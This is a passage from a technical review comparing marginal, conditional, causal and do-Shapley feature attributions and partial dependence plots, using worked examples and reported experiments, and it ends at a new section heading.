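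The second test was a simulated diabetes study with three features: body mass index (BMI), average blood sugar and a glucose reading. BMI affects the chance of diabetes, and both BMI and diabetes raise the two blood measurements. In the simulation, the probability of diabetes is σ(−2 + 0.1(BMI − 25)), or 12 percent at a BMI of 25 and 27 percent at 35. Average blood sugar is

5 + 10Y + 0.01 × BMI² + noise

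where Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

The formula for blood sugar shows why a high BMI got the negative conditional Shapley values mentioned earlier. At a BMI of 25, patients average 11.25 without diabetes and 21.25 with it, so a measurement of 18 almost certainly means diabetes. At a BMI of 35, the averages are 17.25 and 27.25, so the same measurement almost certainly means no diabetes, because the high BMI explains the blood sugar, just as a large breakfast explained the glucose reading.

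With cc-Shapley values, BMI's credit became positive. Neither blood measurement affects BMI or diabetes, so setting them makes no difference, and BMI's cc-Shapley value equals its score on its own, about 0.14 for a BMI of 35. Because nothing affects BMI in this simulation, that score is also its true total effect. If something like poverty raised both BMI and the risk of diabetes, the score would also include that association.

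For the third test, Martin and Haufe used real data on protein signalling, which Sachs and colleagues published in 2005 along with a causal graph. They kept eight proteins, with each level coded as 0, 1 or 2, and predicted the level of one, PKA, from the others. For each protein, they trained a classifier to predict its level from its direct causes, leaving out measurements in which the experimenters had manipulated that protein. They then joined these classifiers into a simulator.

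The protein Jnk received much the same credit under every method. PKC had a slight positive association with PKA on its own, but its conditional Shapley values were mixed or negative. Some high values of the protein P38 also received negative credit. Several colliders lie between these two proteins and PKA. The cc-Shapley values were closer to the score each protein had on its own, and PKC's credit stayed slightly positive.

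This is weaker evidence than the simulated diabetes study because nobody knows the right attribution for these proteins. Martin and Haufe also calculated both kinds of Shapley value on samples from their fitted simulator, so an error in the graph would affect the results. Agreement with the score a protein gets by itself is also a limited test, because that score is one of the terms in the cc-Shapley average.

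### What to change and what to measure

When a patient wants to know how to avoid diabetes, the glucose reading should get zero credit. Taking insulin shortly before the test would lower both the reading and the model's estimate without curing the disease. Giving the reading credit could encourage the patient to try to lower it instead of preventing the disease.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* favours zero credit for a similar reason. It is about which inputs to blame or credit for an outcome, and it treats any credit an effect gets for its cause as an error. Using each variable in its chain X → M → Y as the target in turn gives three tests: Y should get no credit for X, Y none for M, and M none for X. Conditional Shapley values fail all three, and causal Shapley values of the model's output pass only the first.

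The example with X as the target shows why. When all three variables are 1, the best prediction of X is 0.857, compared with an average of 0.5, and the model needs only M to make it. Observing Y gives Y a credit of 0.139, because Y is evidence about M. Setting Y instead removes that credit, and M gets the full 0.357. But M gets credit whether features are observed or set, because the model uses M directly.

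The do-Shapley method gives a patient's glucose reading zero credit, the same as an irrelevant feature such as shoe size. That is useless to a doctor deciding which test to order. Jung and colleagues designed the method to measure causes, so the zero isn't a flaw, but diagnosis is outside the method's scope.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) offer a way to separate these questions in *Null importance*. They define several ways a feature could be irrelevant, without claiming that any one definition is correct. These definitions lead to different conclusions about the breakfast example.

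| Kind of irrelevance | Definition | Glucose | Carbohydrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Setting the feature never changes the distribution of the outcome | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Marginal statistical | The feature is independent of the outcome | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| Conditional statistical | The feature is independent of the outcome once all other features are known | Relevant | Relevant |
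| Predictive | The best possible model does equally well without the feature | Relevant | Relevant |
| Functional | The model's output never depends on the feature | Relevant | Relevant |

In this example, do-Shapley values follow the first row and cc-Shapley values follow the second. Conditional Shapley values credit both features, as the last three rows do. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the first two rows agree for any feature whose values are assigned at random. Breakfast is effectively random here, so it is irrelevant in both senses. Glucose is not random, because diabetes helps determine it.

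They also warn against benchmarking methods against one another unless the methods target the same kind of irrelevance. On that view, the blood-test comparison shows which question each method answers but not which method is best.

cc-Shapley values suit a researcher who is looking for signs of a disease and doesn't want to mistake a breakfast for one. They would mislead a clinic deciding what to record. Asking about breakfast can turn an uncertain diagnosis into a nearly certain one, so the question is well worth asking, even though carbohydrates get a cc-Shapley value of zero. For that decision, the conditional and predictive rows are the right ones.

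### Testing each feature twice

Brain researchers faced the same problem before Shapley values became popular. They often train a decoding model, which predicts an experimental condition from brain activity, and then interpret the features it uses. An encoding model instead predicts brain activity from the condition. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out which causal conclusions each kind of model supports.

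The answer depends on whether the condition is a stimulus, such as a sound the person hears, or a response, such as a movement the person is about to make. Decoding a stimulus is anti-causal prediction, because the stimulus affects the brain. A feature is relevant for encoding if it is associated with the condition on its own, and relevant for decoding if it is associated with the condition once all the other features are known.

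Relevance for decoding does not by itself establish whether a feature is an effect of the stimulus. For example, carbohydrates are relevant for decoding diabetes but are not an effect of it. Thirst is an effect of diabetes, but it is irrelevant once glucose is known. Combining the two tests gives more information.

| Relevant for encoding | Relevant for decoding | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
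|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect of the stimulus | Not a direct cause of the response |
| No | Yes | Provides context | Provides context |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

Carbohydrates belong in the third row. Earlier researchers called such features confounds, but Weichwald and colleagues prefer to say they provide context, because these features contain useful causal information. A feature that becomes relevant only alongside others must either affect one of those others or share a cause with it.

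Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to recordings of electrical brain activity from 18 men told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. Rhythms in some higher brain areas, including the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex, were relevant for encoding but not for decoding, so the instruction seemed to affect them only through other brain activity. The evidence suggested that the instruction directly affected rhythms of 8 to 14 Hz in areas that handle movement or vision.

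The stimulus column is so informative because experimenters can assign stimuli at random, which rules out common causes and reverse causation. Diabetes is not assigned at random, so the first row can mislabel a feature. In the simulated study, BMI is relevant for both encoding and decoding, so that row would label it an effect of diabetes, although it is a cause. For most diagnostic data, relevance alone shows only that a feature causes the disease, results from it, or shares a cause with it.

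The rules also assume that the tests detect every association, and that no variables are independent merely because their effects happen to cancel out. A small study can easily miss a weak association, which can put a feature in the wrong row. The two coin flips violate the second assumption. Together they determine the outcome, but neither predicts it alone, so the rules would wrongly classify each flip as providing context rather than as a cause.

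## Is the question about the model or about the world?

The negative credit for carbohydrates in the blood-test example correctly describes the model but not the world. Janzing and colleagues argue that an attribution for a model's output should describe only the model, and that marginal Shapley values are therefore the right choice.

They distinguish a real feature from the number that a program receives. A patient's blood glucose is a real feature, and the 135 that a nurse types into a form is an input. The two are normally equal, but the nurse could type 180 without changing the patient's blood glucose.

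### Only the inputs cause the output

In Janzing and colleagues' causal graph, the real features can affect one another or share hidden causes. Each real feature has an arrow to its own input, and each input has an arrow to the output. The inputs don't affect one another, and nothing else affects the output directly.

Setting the inputs in a coalition S cuts the arrows that come into them from their real features. The other inputs keep their arrows, and so keep their ordinary joint distribution:

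E[output | do(x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The back-door criterion gives the same result. Any back-door path from an input runs back to its real feature, across to another real feature, and forward through that feature's input:

input 1 ← real feature 1 … real feature 2 → input 2 → output

Input 2 blocks this path and is not an effect of input 1. The other inputs therefore always satisfy the criterion, and the adjustment formula becomes

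E[output | do(x_S)] = Σ_{x_rest} f(x_S, x_rest) P(x_rest)

The causal graph from a model's inputs to its output doesn't need the defence that causal graphs of the world usually do, because the program computes its output from its inputs alone. Hidden common causes of the real features therefore don't confound the effect of the inputs on the output. Nor does it matter if the outcome causes the features, as diabetes raises glucose, because the formula concerns the model's output and not the disease.

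### Credit for an ignored feature

Janzing and colleagues use the earlier example of two matching binary features, where the model f(x1, x2) = x1 ignores the second, to support this view. Marginal values give feature 2 no credit. Conditional values give it

φ_2 = ½ (x1 − ½) + ½ (x1 − x1) = x1/2 − 1/4

which is 0.25 when both features are 1 and −0.25 when both are 0, so it is never zero.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two kinds of value numerically on linear models, taking α_j(x_j − E[X_j]) as the correct credit for feature j, where α_j is its coefficient. One set of tests used simulated, normally distributed data with three or ten features, some with coefficients of zero. The other used 10,299 records of smartphone sensor data. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four sensor features at random and fitted a linear model to predict one from the other three. Marginal values came closer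 to the correct credit in both sets of tests.

These results can't settle the dispute, because the benchmark, α_j(x_j − E[X_j]), is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. Only estimation error could make the marginal values differ from it. The experiments measure how much conditioning changes the attributions, but they don't show which attributions are right.

### Partial dependence plots

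A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To plot the point for an income of $30,000, a program sets every income in the dataset to $30,000, leaves the other inputs unchanged and averages the predictions. The curve is the marginal value function for a coalition of one feature.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that the formula for partial dependence plots is the same as Pearl's adjustment formula. The plot always shows how an input affects the model's output. It also shows how the real feature affects the outcome if the model's predictions are close to the true expected outcome and the other features satisfy the back-door criterion.

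Two plots of house prices in 506 areas of Boston show the difference. For the first, which covers air pollution, Zhao and Hastie assume that pollution affects none of the other measured variables, such as crime and the age of the houses, and that these variables block the back-door paths. If both assumptions hold, the plot estimates the effect of pollution on prices. In all three models they trained, prices barely change until nitrogen oxides reach about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution or some remaining confounding causes the drop.

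The second plot is for distance from the city's employment centres. Homes farther out cost more in the raw data. Zhao and Hastie take this association as the total effect of distance, because the other variables are unlikely to affect an area's location. In the model's curves, however, homes closer to the centres cost more among areas that are otherwise alike, though the difference is substantial only very near the city. The plot holds the crime rate fixed even though location may affect crime, so it shows only a direct effect. For this feature, the raw association gives the total effect, which the marginal function misses.

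Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, prove that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, which are the effects of changing a feature while everything it affects keeps its original value. In their example, parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S:

F = 2P³ + noise, S = F − P² + noise

Raising income from 0 to 1.5 increases the expected salary by 2 × 1.5³ − 1.5² = 4.5. A partial dependence plot of a perfect model would instead fall by 1.5² = 2.25, because it holds funding fixed.

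Loftus and colleagues also trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on data from these equations. Its plot rises with income, which contradicts even the true direct effect. This is probably because income and funding rise together in the data, so few cases show the effect of income alone. For their own plots, they use a causal model of the features to work out how funding responds to income, and they draw the total and direct effects as separate curves.

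### When changing an input reveals a cause

In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) ask the more modest question of whether a feature is a direct cause of the outcome. They switch one binary input from 0 to 1 in every case, hold the other inputs fixed and average the change in the prediction.

They prove that a nonzero average identifies a direct cause under four conditions:

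- The data include every relevant variable.
- No feature is an effect of the outcome.
- The model reproduces the true conditional probabilities.
- The data contain every dependence that the causal graph implies.

The analyst doesn't need to know how the features affect one another. In the salary example, the method would pick out education and seniority but not age. It would fail on the blood test, where the model responds to glucose because diabetes raises glucose.

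A zero average does not rule out a direct cause, although the theorem states that it does. A treatment that helps half of the patients and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero. Raskutti and colleagues make a similar point about causal Shapley values, which can be zero because positive and negative contributions cancel.

Hidden variables weaken the result. If nobody records the temperature, a model that predicts crime will respond to ice cream sales. Cheng and colleagues accept this as a correct result, because ice cream sales are a proxy for a hidden cause. That may satisfy someone who is checking whether the model has found something real, but closing the ice cream shops wouldn't reduce crime. Cheng and colleagues advise against using the method if a hidden cause has no measured cause or effect among the features.

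Cheng and colleagues tested the method on data from random causal graphs.

| Hidden causes of the outcome | Agreement with the true direct causes |
|---|---|
| None | 93–99% |
| Some, each with a measured cause or proxy | 84–99% |
| Some with neither | 69–86% |

The score appears to be the share of true causes that the method found, which would leave false alarms uncounted.

In another test, a logistic regression and a random forest predicted the cost of car damage from simulated insurance data. Both were 98.6 percent accurate. The regression's six most influential inputs all described damage to the car or theft, which are direct causes of the cost. The forest's top five included two levels of accident severity, which is not a direct cause. So accuracy alone doesn't show that the features a model relies on are the ones that directly cause the outcome.

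### Root causes and impossible inputs

Heskes and colleagues accept that marginal values describe the program, but object that these values can give no credit to root causes, such as the season in the bike rental example. They therefore choose not to separate features from inputs. They call their own values "causal" because "interventional" already referred to explanations of the program alone.

Another objection is that marginal values depend on inputs that could never occur. In the example with two matching features, computing the marginal function with feature 2 set to 1 requires running the model on the input (0, 1), which never occurs because the features always match. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show the same problem with images of handwritten digits. The calculation removes pixels by replacing them with pixels from other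 digits, and the result often doesn't look like a digit.

A model can behave arbitrarily on such inputs. These three models give identical predictions whenever the two features match. The credits are for the case where both features are 1.

| Model | Marginal credit: feature 1, feature 2 | Conditional credit: feature 1, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x2 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
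| x1 + 10(x1 − x2) | 5.5, −5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The differences in the marginal column are useful for debugging the program, because the third model's large credits are a sign that it would fail badly if the features ever stopped matching. But the same credits are misleading for someone who wants to know what the model does with real cases. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) makes the related point that a model that is perfect on all realistic data can still have very different Shapley values from the true function. It proposes restricting interventions to the region where data exist.

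A developer could exploit this gap to hide bias. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 percent of the data, but the marginal Shapley value of sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. Conditional values were similar for both models because other features still carried information about sex.

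Frye and colleagues also tested explanations of outliers. In their simulated data, each ordinary case has 20 features that are all near 0 or all near 1. In an outlier, the first five features are near the opposite value from the rest. A model detected every outlier. They counted an explanation as correct if those five features received the most credit. Marginal values failed in a quarter of cases when there was little noise and in two thirds when there was more. Conditional values failed much less often. The marginal calculation replaces some features with values from another case, which often mixes values near 0 with values near 1 and so creates new outliers.

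Like the experiments by Janzing and colleagues, the benchmark favours one side. The first five features are the right answer to the question of what is unusual about the case, but that question is about the data. They are not necessarily the inputs the model responds to most.

Realistic inputs don't necessarily make an explanation easier to understand. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts found a more extreme version of marginal values the clearest. This version draws each missing feature independently, so it also breaks the links among the missing features and produces impossible inputs more often.

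### Two tests with opposite winners

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* argues that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose, and supports this with two tests. The first uses a logistic regression trained on LendingClub loans to predict default. For each applicant, the test ranks the features by Shapley value and sets up to ten of them, one by one, to their averages. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster than following the conditional one.

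Marginal values were almost certain to do best on this test. The test sets one input to its average, and in a linear model, marginal values equal the resulting change in the model's score. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without affecting the others. But paying off a debt may also change an applicant's savings and credit history. Someone deciding what to do in the world needs causal Shapley values of the model's output.

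The second test uses the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. The outcome is a simulated drug response, equal to the total activity of 40 of the genes plus noise. The model is a Lasso regression, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditioning gives credit to genes that the Lasso dropped.

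Changing the model worked about as well. Marginal values from Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, recovered a similar number of the genes that have an effect. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. Both approaches credit genes that have no effect but are correlated with genes that do, so they are better for choosing which genes to test than for identifying causes.

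### The case for observing

The main argument for conditional values is that they measure information. If the model gives the true probability of the outcome, the conditional value of a coalition is P(y | x_S), the best forecast from those features alone. Frye and colleagues checked this with a survey of drug use. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken ten other drugs. They then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional values.

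Conditioning is also the right way to predict the model's output when some feature values are missing. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) note in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that the conditional expectation predicts the output from the known features with the smallest expected squared error. In the example with two matching features, if only x2 = 1 is known, the conditional function correctly predicts 1, while the marginal function predicts 0.5.

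Conditional values can also help find proxies for a protected attribute. If a lender's model uses postcode but not ethnicity, the marginal value of ethnicity is zero. An auditor can add ethnicity as a feature in the explanation, and its conditional value will be nonzero if postcode reveals it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* demonstrates this with health data on 25,535 people. A linear model predicted deaths within five years without using body mass index, but body mass index had a nonzero conditional value because it is correlated with features such as waist size.

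The size of this credit is hard to interpret because it depends on which other features the auditor lists. With two matching features, the one the model uses gets 0.25. Adding a third copy that the model also ignores reduces this to 0.17. A simpler audit compares the average prediction in each group, which doesn't change when someone adds a feature to the list. Neither measure shows whether the model is using a proxy or something legitimate that differs between the groups.

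Conditional values can't show that a model uses a feature, because features the model ignores can also receive credit. An applicant can't use them to decide which input to change either. They only show the effect of changing a feature in the world when observing the feature gives the same results as setting it, so a high value for the gene test or the audit is not evidence that it affects the outcome.

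### What "interventional" means in SHAP

Part of the confusion comes from the history of the SHAP software. Its creators defined the value function as a conditional expectation but approximated it with the marginal one, assuming that features were independent. Aas and colleagues saw this approximation as a source of error and developed better estimates of the conditional expectation. Janzing and colleagues replied that the marginal expectation was the right quantity to begin with, so correcting it was a mistake.

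The current documentation for SHAP's TreeExplainer, which explains models built from decision trees, lists three settings.

| Setting | Background data | How it handles missing features |
|---|---|---|
| "interventional" | Required | Takes their values from the background cases, which gives marginal Shapley values |
| "tree_path_dependent" | Not required | Follows both branches at a split, weighted by how many training cases took each |
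| "auto", the default since version 0.47 | Optional | Uses the first method if the user supplies background data and the second if not |

The documentation says that the first setting treats dependence "according to the rules dictated by causal inference" and cites Janzing and colleagues. That description is correct for interventions on the program's inputs. But the user never supplies a causal graph, so the setting can't account for how one feature affects another in the world.

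The second setting does not give conditional values either. If a tree splits only on feature 1, the setting gives feature 2 no credit, even when the two features always match. Frye and colleagues found that its results on the drug survey roughly resembled marginal values, with extra credit for the most predictive feature, because trees tend to split on such features first.

Recent papers still disagree about the terms. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) states that recent versions use the marginal function by default, which is true only if the user supplies background data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) treats the "interventional" setting as an inexact version of "causal/conditional SHAP in the sense of Janzing", although Janzing and colleagues argued against conditioning. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026)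 lists the conditional methods of Aas and Frye as interventional.

### Separating dependence from interaction

A single importance score can also combine unrelated effects. One common score measures how much worse a model predicts without a feature. If two features always match, each scores zero because the other can replace it. In the exclusive-or example, each coin flip scores high even though it predicts nothing alone.

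König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, divide such scores into what a feature contributes alone, what it contributes through interactions, and what comes from its dependence on other features. They prove that this division is unique. A matching feature would then show a large contribution of its own, offset by dependence, instead of an unexplained zero.

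*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) transforms dependent features into "disentangled" ones, then scores those. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* had suggested a similar step, because marginal and conditional values agree when features are independent. But different causal graphs can produce the same dependence, so separating dependence from interaction doesn't show which feature affects which.

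Other recent papers recommend that researchers report more about their calculations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist, arguing that every attribution method makes assumptions about things like the value function and the reference cases. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* says that two packages for conditional values, shapr and xplainfi, provide no confidence intervals with established guarantees for the importance scores they report.

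Naming the value function would already resolve many of these disagreements, because each one answers a different question.

| Question | Value function | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| How does the program respond if someone changes some inputs and leaves the rest alone? | Marginal: E[f(x_S, X_rest)] | The model and a set of reference cases |
| What would the model predict if someone changed these features in the world? | Interventional, for the output: E[f(X) given do(X_S = x_S)] | The model and the causal relationships among the features |
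| What would happen to the outcome if someone changed these features in the world? | Interventional, for the outcome: E[Y given do(X_S = x_S)] | The causal relationships among the features and the outcome |
| What should the model predict when only these values are known? | Conditional: E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | The model and the distribution of the missing features given the known ones |
| Do the predictions carry information about an attribute that the model doesn't use? | Conditional, with the attribute added as a feature | The same, plus data on the attribute |

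## How are attributions computed with the back-door paths blocked?

Jung and colleagues give the example of a video streaming company that wants to know how sales calls, discounts, reported bugs and other features affect whether customers stay. The company has only its records of what happened, and it can't rerun those events with different features as it could rerun a model with different inputs. To calculate do-Shapley values, it has to estimate v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] for each coalition S from those records and a causal graph.

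Jung and colleagues prove that do-Shapley values are the only attribution with these four properties:

- The credits add up to the effect of setting every feature, measured from the average outcome.
- A feature gets no credit if setting it never affects the outcome, whichever other features someone has also set.
- Two features get equal credit if setting one always has the same effect as setting the other.
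- The credits of a coalition's members add up to approximately the effect of setting them all, with the smallest possible weighted squared error over all coalitions.

The proof derives the interventional value function from the properties, without assuming any value function in advance. But the approximation in the last property can be rough. In the earlier salary example, education gets a credit of 0.256 for the older, senior graduate, while granting everyone a degree raises the expected outcome by 0.406. An analyst who wants the effect of a particular intervention should use the value function directly.

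### A formula for each coalition

Different coalitions have different back-door paths, so they need different adjustments. These are the formulas for the salary example, where a, e and s are the values of age, education and seniority.

| Features set | Expected outcome |
|---|---|
| Age | E[Y given a] |
| Education | Σ_a E[Y given e, a] P(a) |
| Seniority | Σ_e E[Y given s, e] P(e) |
| Age, education | E[Y given a, e] |
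| Age, seniority | Σ_e E[Y given s, e] P(e given a) |
| Education, seniority | E[Y given e, s] |

Adding age to a coalition containing only seniority changes the weights from P(e) to P(e | a), because setting someone's age would change their education. An analyst can work out six formulas by hand, but K features have 2^K coalitions, more than a million for 20 features. If there are no hidden common causes, the general product formula given earlier covers every coalition, but the analyst still has to estimate different terms for different coalitions. With hidden common causes, even the form of the formula may differ between coalitions.

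Some of the formulas may also not exist. According to Jung and colleagues, they all exist if no feature is connected to one of its own direct effects by a chain of hidden common causes. A program can check this condition quickly without going through the coalitions.

They also developed three estimators, which cover graphs with no hidden common causes and a simpler case in which no feature affects another. Estimating the value of granting everyone a degree illustrates how each one works.

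- Outcome regression is the calculation used earlier. It predicts the outcome for each age group with a degree, then averages over the whole firm.
- Inverse probability weighting uses only the existing graduates, but gives more weight to those who were unlikely to have a degree. Since 75 percent of older employees are graduates, each older graduate counts 1/0.75 = 1.33 times. Each younger graduate counts 1/0.25 = 4 times. The 300 older graduates then represent 400 people and the 300 younger ones represent 1,200, which are the true sizes of the age groups.
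- Double machine learning combines the two, using the weights to correct errors in the regression. It still converges on the right answer if either the regression or the weights are wrong, as long as the other is right.

All three methods give 0.799 here because the probabilities are exact. In simulations with 100 to 1,000 cases, they performed about equally well when every part was correctly specified. When Jung and colleagues deliberately misspecified the regression or the weights, or added errors that shrank slowly as the sample grew, double machine learning was the most reliable.

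### One model for every coalition

Parafita and colleagues avoid the separate formulas by simulating the interventions. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit one causal model to the data. It has a rule for each variable that generates its value from its direct causes and random noise.
2. For a given coalition, replace the rules of its members with fixed values. This cuts the arrows into them.
3. Generate many cases by running the remaining rules in causal order.
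4. Average the outcome over these cases.

In the salary example, the fitted rules are P(a), P(e | a), P(s | a, e) and P(y | e, s). To simulate granting degrees, the program draws an age, sets education to 1 and draws a seniority that depends on both. A quarter of the simulated employees are older, as in the firm, so the average outcome approaches 0.799. To simulate promotions, it draws an age and then an education, sets seniority to 1 and gets an average of 0.5875. The same four rules work for every coalition. The program never revises a simulated employee's age because of their degree, so no anti-causal effect can arise.

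The fitted rules don't have to match the real mechanisms. One analyst might use decision trees and another a neural network, with different noise in each. If an effect is identifiable, some formula expresses it using only the distribution of the observed data, such as Σ_a E[Y | e, a] P(a) for education. Two models that follow the graph and reproduce this distribution exactly have the same value for every term of the formula, so simulating with either gives the same effect, even if nobody has written the formula down.

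This guarantee fails when the effect is not identifiable. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* with a hidden variable U that affects both X and Y. In one model, X = U and Y = X − U + noise. In another, X = U and Y is only noise. Both models produce the same data, because X and U cancel in the first. But setting X to 5 raises the expected Y to 5 in the first model and leaves it at 0 in the second.

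Parafita and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic graph whose true do-Shapley values they could calculate. They compared several kinds of causal model in 30 runs, each with 1,000 new samples. Models that fitted the data better gave more accurate attributions. A linear model did worst, while flexible neural models came close to the true values, including in a second test with a hidden common cause. All the models used the correct graph, so the tests show how well the method estimates effects when the analyst's causal assumptions are right.

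Unlike double machine learning, simulation has no second estimate to protect against errors in the first. If the rule for education is slightly wrong, the error carries over into seniority and then into salary. Parafita and colleagues did not compare the two approaches directly, because they would have had to adapt the formula-based estimators to each coalition by hand.

do-Shapley values explain the expected outcome for a case, not the actual one. In the earlier bike chain, the season and temperature of one day account for 60 extra rentals. If people actually rented 67 extra bikes, 7 remain unexplained. Parafita and colleagues prove that these 7 are the do-Shapley value of the outcome's own noise, provided the noise is simply added to the outcome and no hidden common cause affects the outcome. The credits for season and temperature stay the same.

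### Coalitions with the same value

Some features and coalitions need no simulation. A feature that has no directed path to the outcome, such as the glucose reading in the blood test, always gets an attribution of zero, so the program can remove it at the start.

A member of a coalition is redundant if the other members block all its directed paths to the outcome. In the chain A → B → Y, setting A changes nothing once B is set, so v({A, B}) = v({B}). Three coalitions are then enough: the empty one, {A} and {B}. The Shapley values are

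φ_A = ½ ( v({A}) − v({}) ) + ½ ( v({B}) − v({B}) ) = ½ ( v({A}) − v({}) )

φ_B = ½ ( v({B}) − v({}) ) + ½ ( v({B}) − v({A}) )

In the bike chain, where A is the season and B is the temperature, the three values are 0, 20 and 60.

Parafita and colleagues' algorithm goes through the members of a coalition in reverse causal order. It removes each member whose paths to the outcome are all blocked by later members, then checks whether it has already simulated the reduced coalition. An older shortcut, designed for conditional Shapley values, only skips comparisons that must be zero. It would skip v({A, B}) − v({B}) when calculating A's credit, but would still have to evaluate v({A, B}) to calculate B's.

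The saving depends on how many arrows are missing. In the salary example, only age is ever redundant, and only when both education and seniority are in the coalition, so seven of the eight coalitions still need their own value. There is no saving if every feature affects the outcome directly, or if the model being explained uses every feature, since each input then has its own arrow to the output.

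Parafita and colleagues measured how much computation the algorithm saved on random graphs with 5 to 20 features, excluding graphs in which every feature directly caused the outcome. When each possible arrow had a 10 percent chance of being present, the algorithm eliminated about 90 percent of the coalition evaluations in the larger graphs. When the chance was 25 percent, the whole calculation was about twice as fast as with an ordinary cache, which reuses a result only when exactly the same coalition recurs.

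The saving was smaller in a single run with 100 features and 1,000 random orders.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| No stored results | 26 min 1 s |
| Ordinary cache | 25 min 20 s |
| Cache with redundant members removed | 21 min 14 s |

A thousand orderings of 100 features pass through at most about 99,000 of the roughly 10^30 possible coalitions. Few coalitions come up twice, so the ordinary cache hardly helped. Removing redundant members made more coalitions match, but the total time fell by only 18 percent. Fitting the causal model took 16 seconds, so almost all the time went into simulating interventions.

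### Exact values

Sampling random orders gives only an estimate. Witter and colleagues calculate do-Shapley values exactly by grouping together coalitions that must have the same value. They then write each Shapley value as a weighted sum with one term per group. For the bike chain, the terms are as follows.

| Group of coalitions | Value | Weight for season | Weight for temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
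| Neither feature | 0 | −½ | −½ |
| Season only | 20 | ½ | −½ |
| Temperature, with or without season | 60 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives the same credits as before, 10 for the season and 50 for the temperature.

The algorithm finds the groups without listing every coalition. It starts with the coalition of all features, identifies the members that still have an unblocked path to the outcome, and removes each one separately to form a new coalition. Every coalition formed this way is the largest in its group, and repeating the step on the new coalitions reaches every group. A chain of 20 features has 1,048,576 coalitions but only 21 groups, counting the empty coalition. When every feature affects the outcome directly, each coalition is its own group.

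Witter and colleagues learned causal graphs from 156 real datasets and found that the number of groups was usually well below the maximum. When there are too many groups to evaluate, their method samples coalitions without evaluating any group twice. In tests on the smaller graphs, its error fell to rounding error once the number of evaluations reached the number of groups. Existing estimators still had noticeable errors after twice as many evaluations. Because the learned graphs were assumed to be correct, these tests measured only the accuracy of the calculation.

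Witter and colleagues also make it easier to check whether the values are identifiable. They prove that if the effect of setting each feature on its own is identifiable, the effect of setting any coalition is too. For 20 features, the analyst therefore needs 20 checks instead of more than a million, and can do them before fitting a model. Parafita and colleagues checked each coalition as it came up, so a failure near the end could waste hours of simulation.

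### Working from a partial causal order

An analyst who knows the complete causal order of the features can compute the attributions without knowing every arrow, as long as there are no hidden common causes. A program can generate each feature from all the earlier ones instead of only from its direct causes. The results are the same, although knowing which arrows are missing saves computation.

When the order is only partial, the method of Heskes and colleagues puts features whose order is unknown into the same group. The analyst then states whether the associations within each group come from a hidden common cause or from the features influencing one another. For a coalition S, the program goes through the groups in order and draws values for the features outside S.

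- In a group with a hidden common cause, it draws them given the earlier groups only. Setting one member doesn't affect the others.
- In a group with mutual influence, it draws them given the earlier groups and any members of the same group that are in S.

Olsen's *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations* shows how the R package shapr does this for the bike rental data. The groups, in the same order as before, are trend, season (the cosine and sine of the date) and weather. If the coalition contains only the cosine, the program draws a trend from the data, then a sine given that trend, then the weather given the trend, the sine and the fixed cosine. A conditional calculation would instead draw all six missing features given the cosine, so the season could change the expected trend.

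Olsen treats the cosine and sine as having a common cause, which is reasonable because both depend on the date. But fixing one while drawing the other produces pairs that don't match any date, so the method uses impossible inputs, as marginal Shapley values do.

Choosing the wrong type of group can bring back errors the method was meant to remove. In the salary example, the analyst might know that age comes first but not whether education affects seniority or seniority affects education.

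| Assumed order | Value of setting education | Value of setting seniority |
|---|---|---|
| Age, then education, then seniority (correct) | 0.799 | 0.588 |
| Age, then a group with a hidden common cause | 0.705 | 0.588 |
| Age, then a group with mutual influence | 0.799 | 0.760 |

Assuming a common cause removes the real effect of education on seniority, while assuming mutual influence keeps that effect but adds a false effect of seniority on education, so neither assumption gets both attribution values right.

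The original software by Heskes and colleagues assumed that the features were normally distributed. The shapr package also offers methods for other distributions. It can calculate asymmetric values too, which need only 20 of the 128 coalitions in the bike example.

### Credit for arrows instead of features

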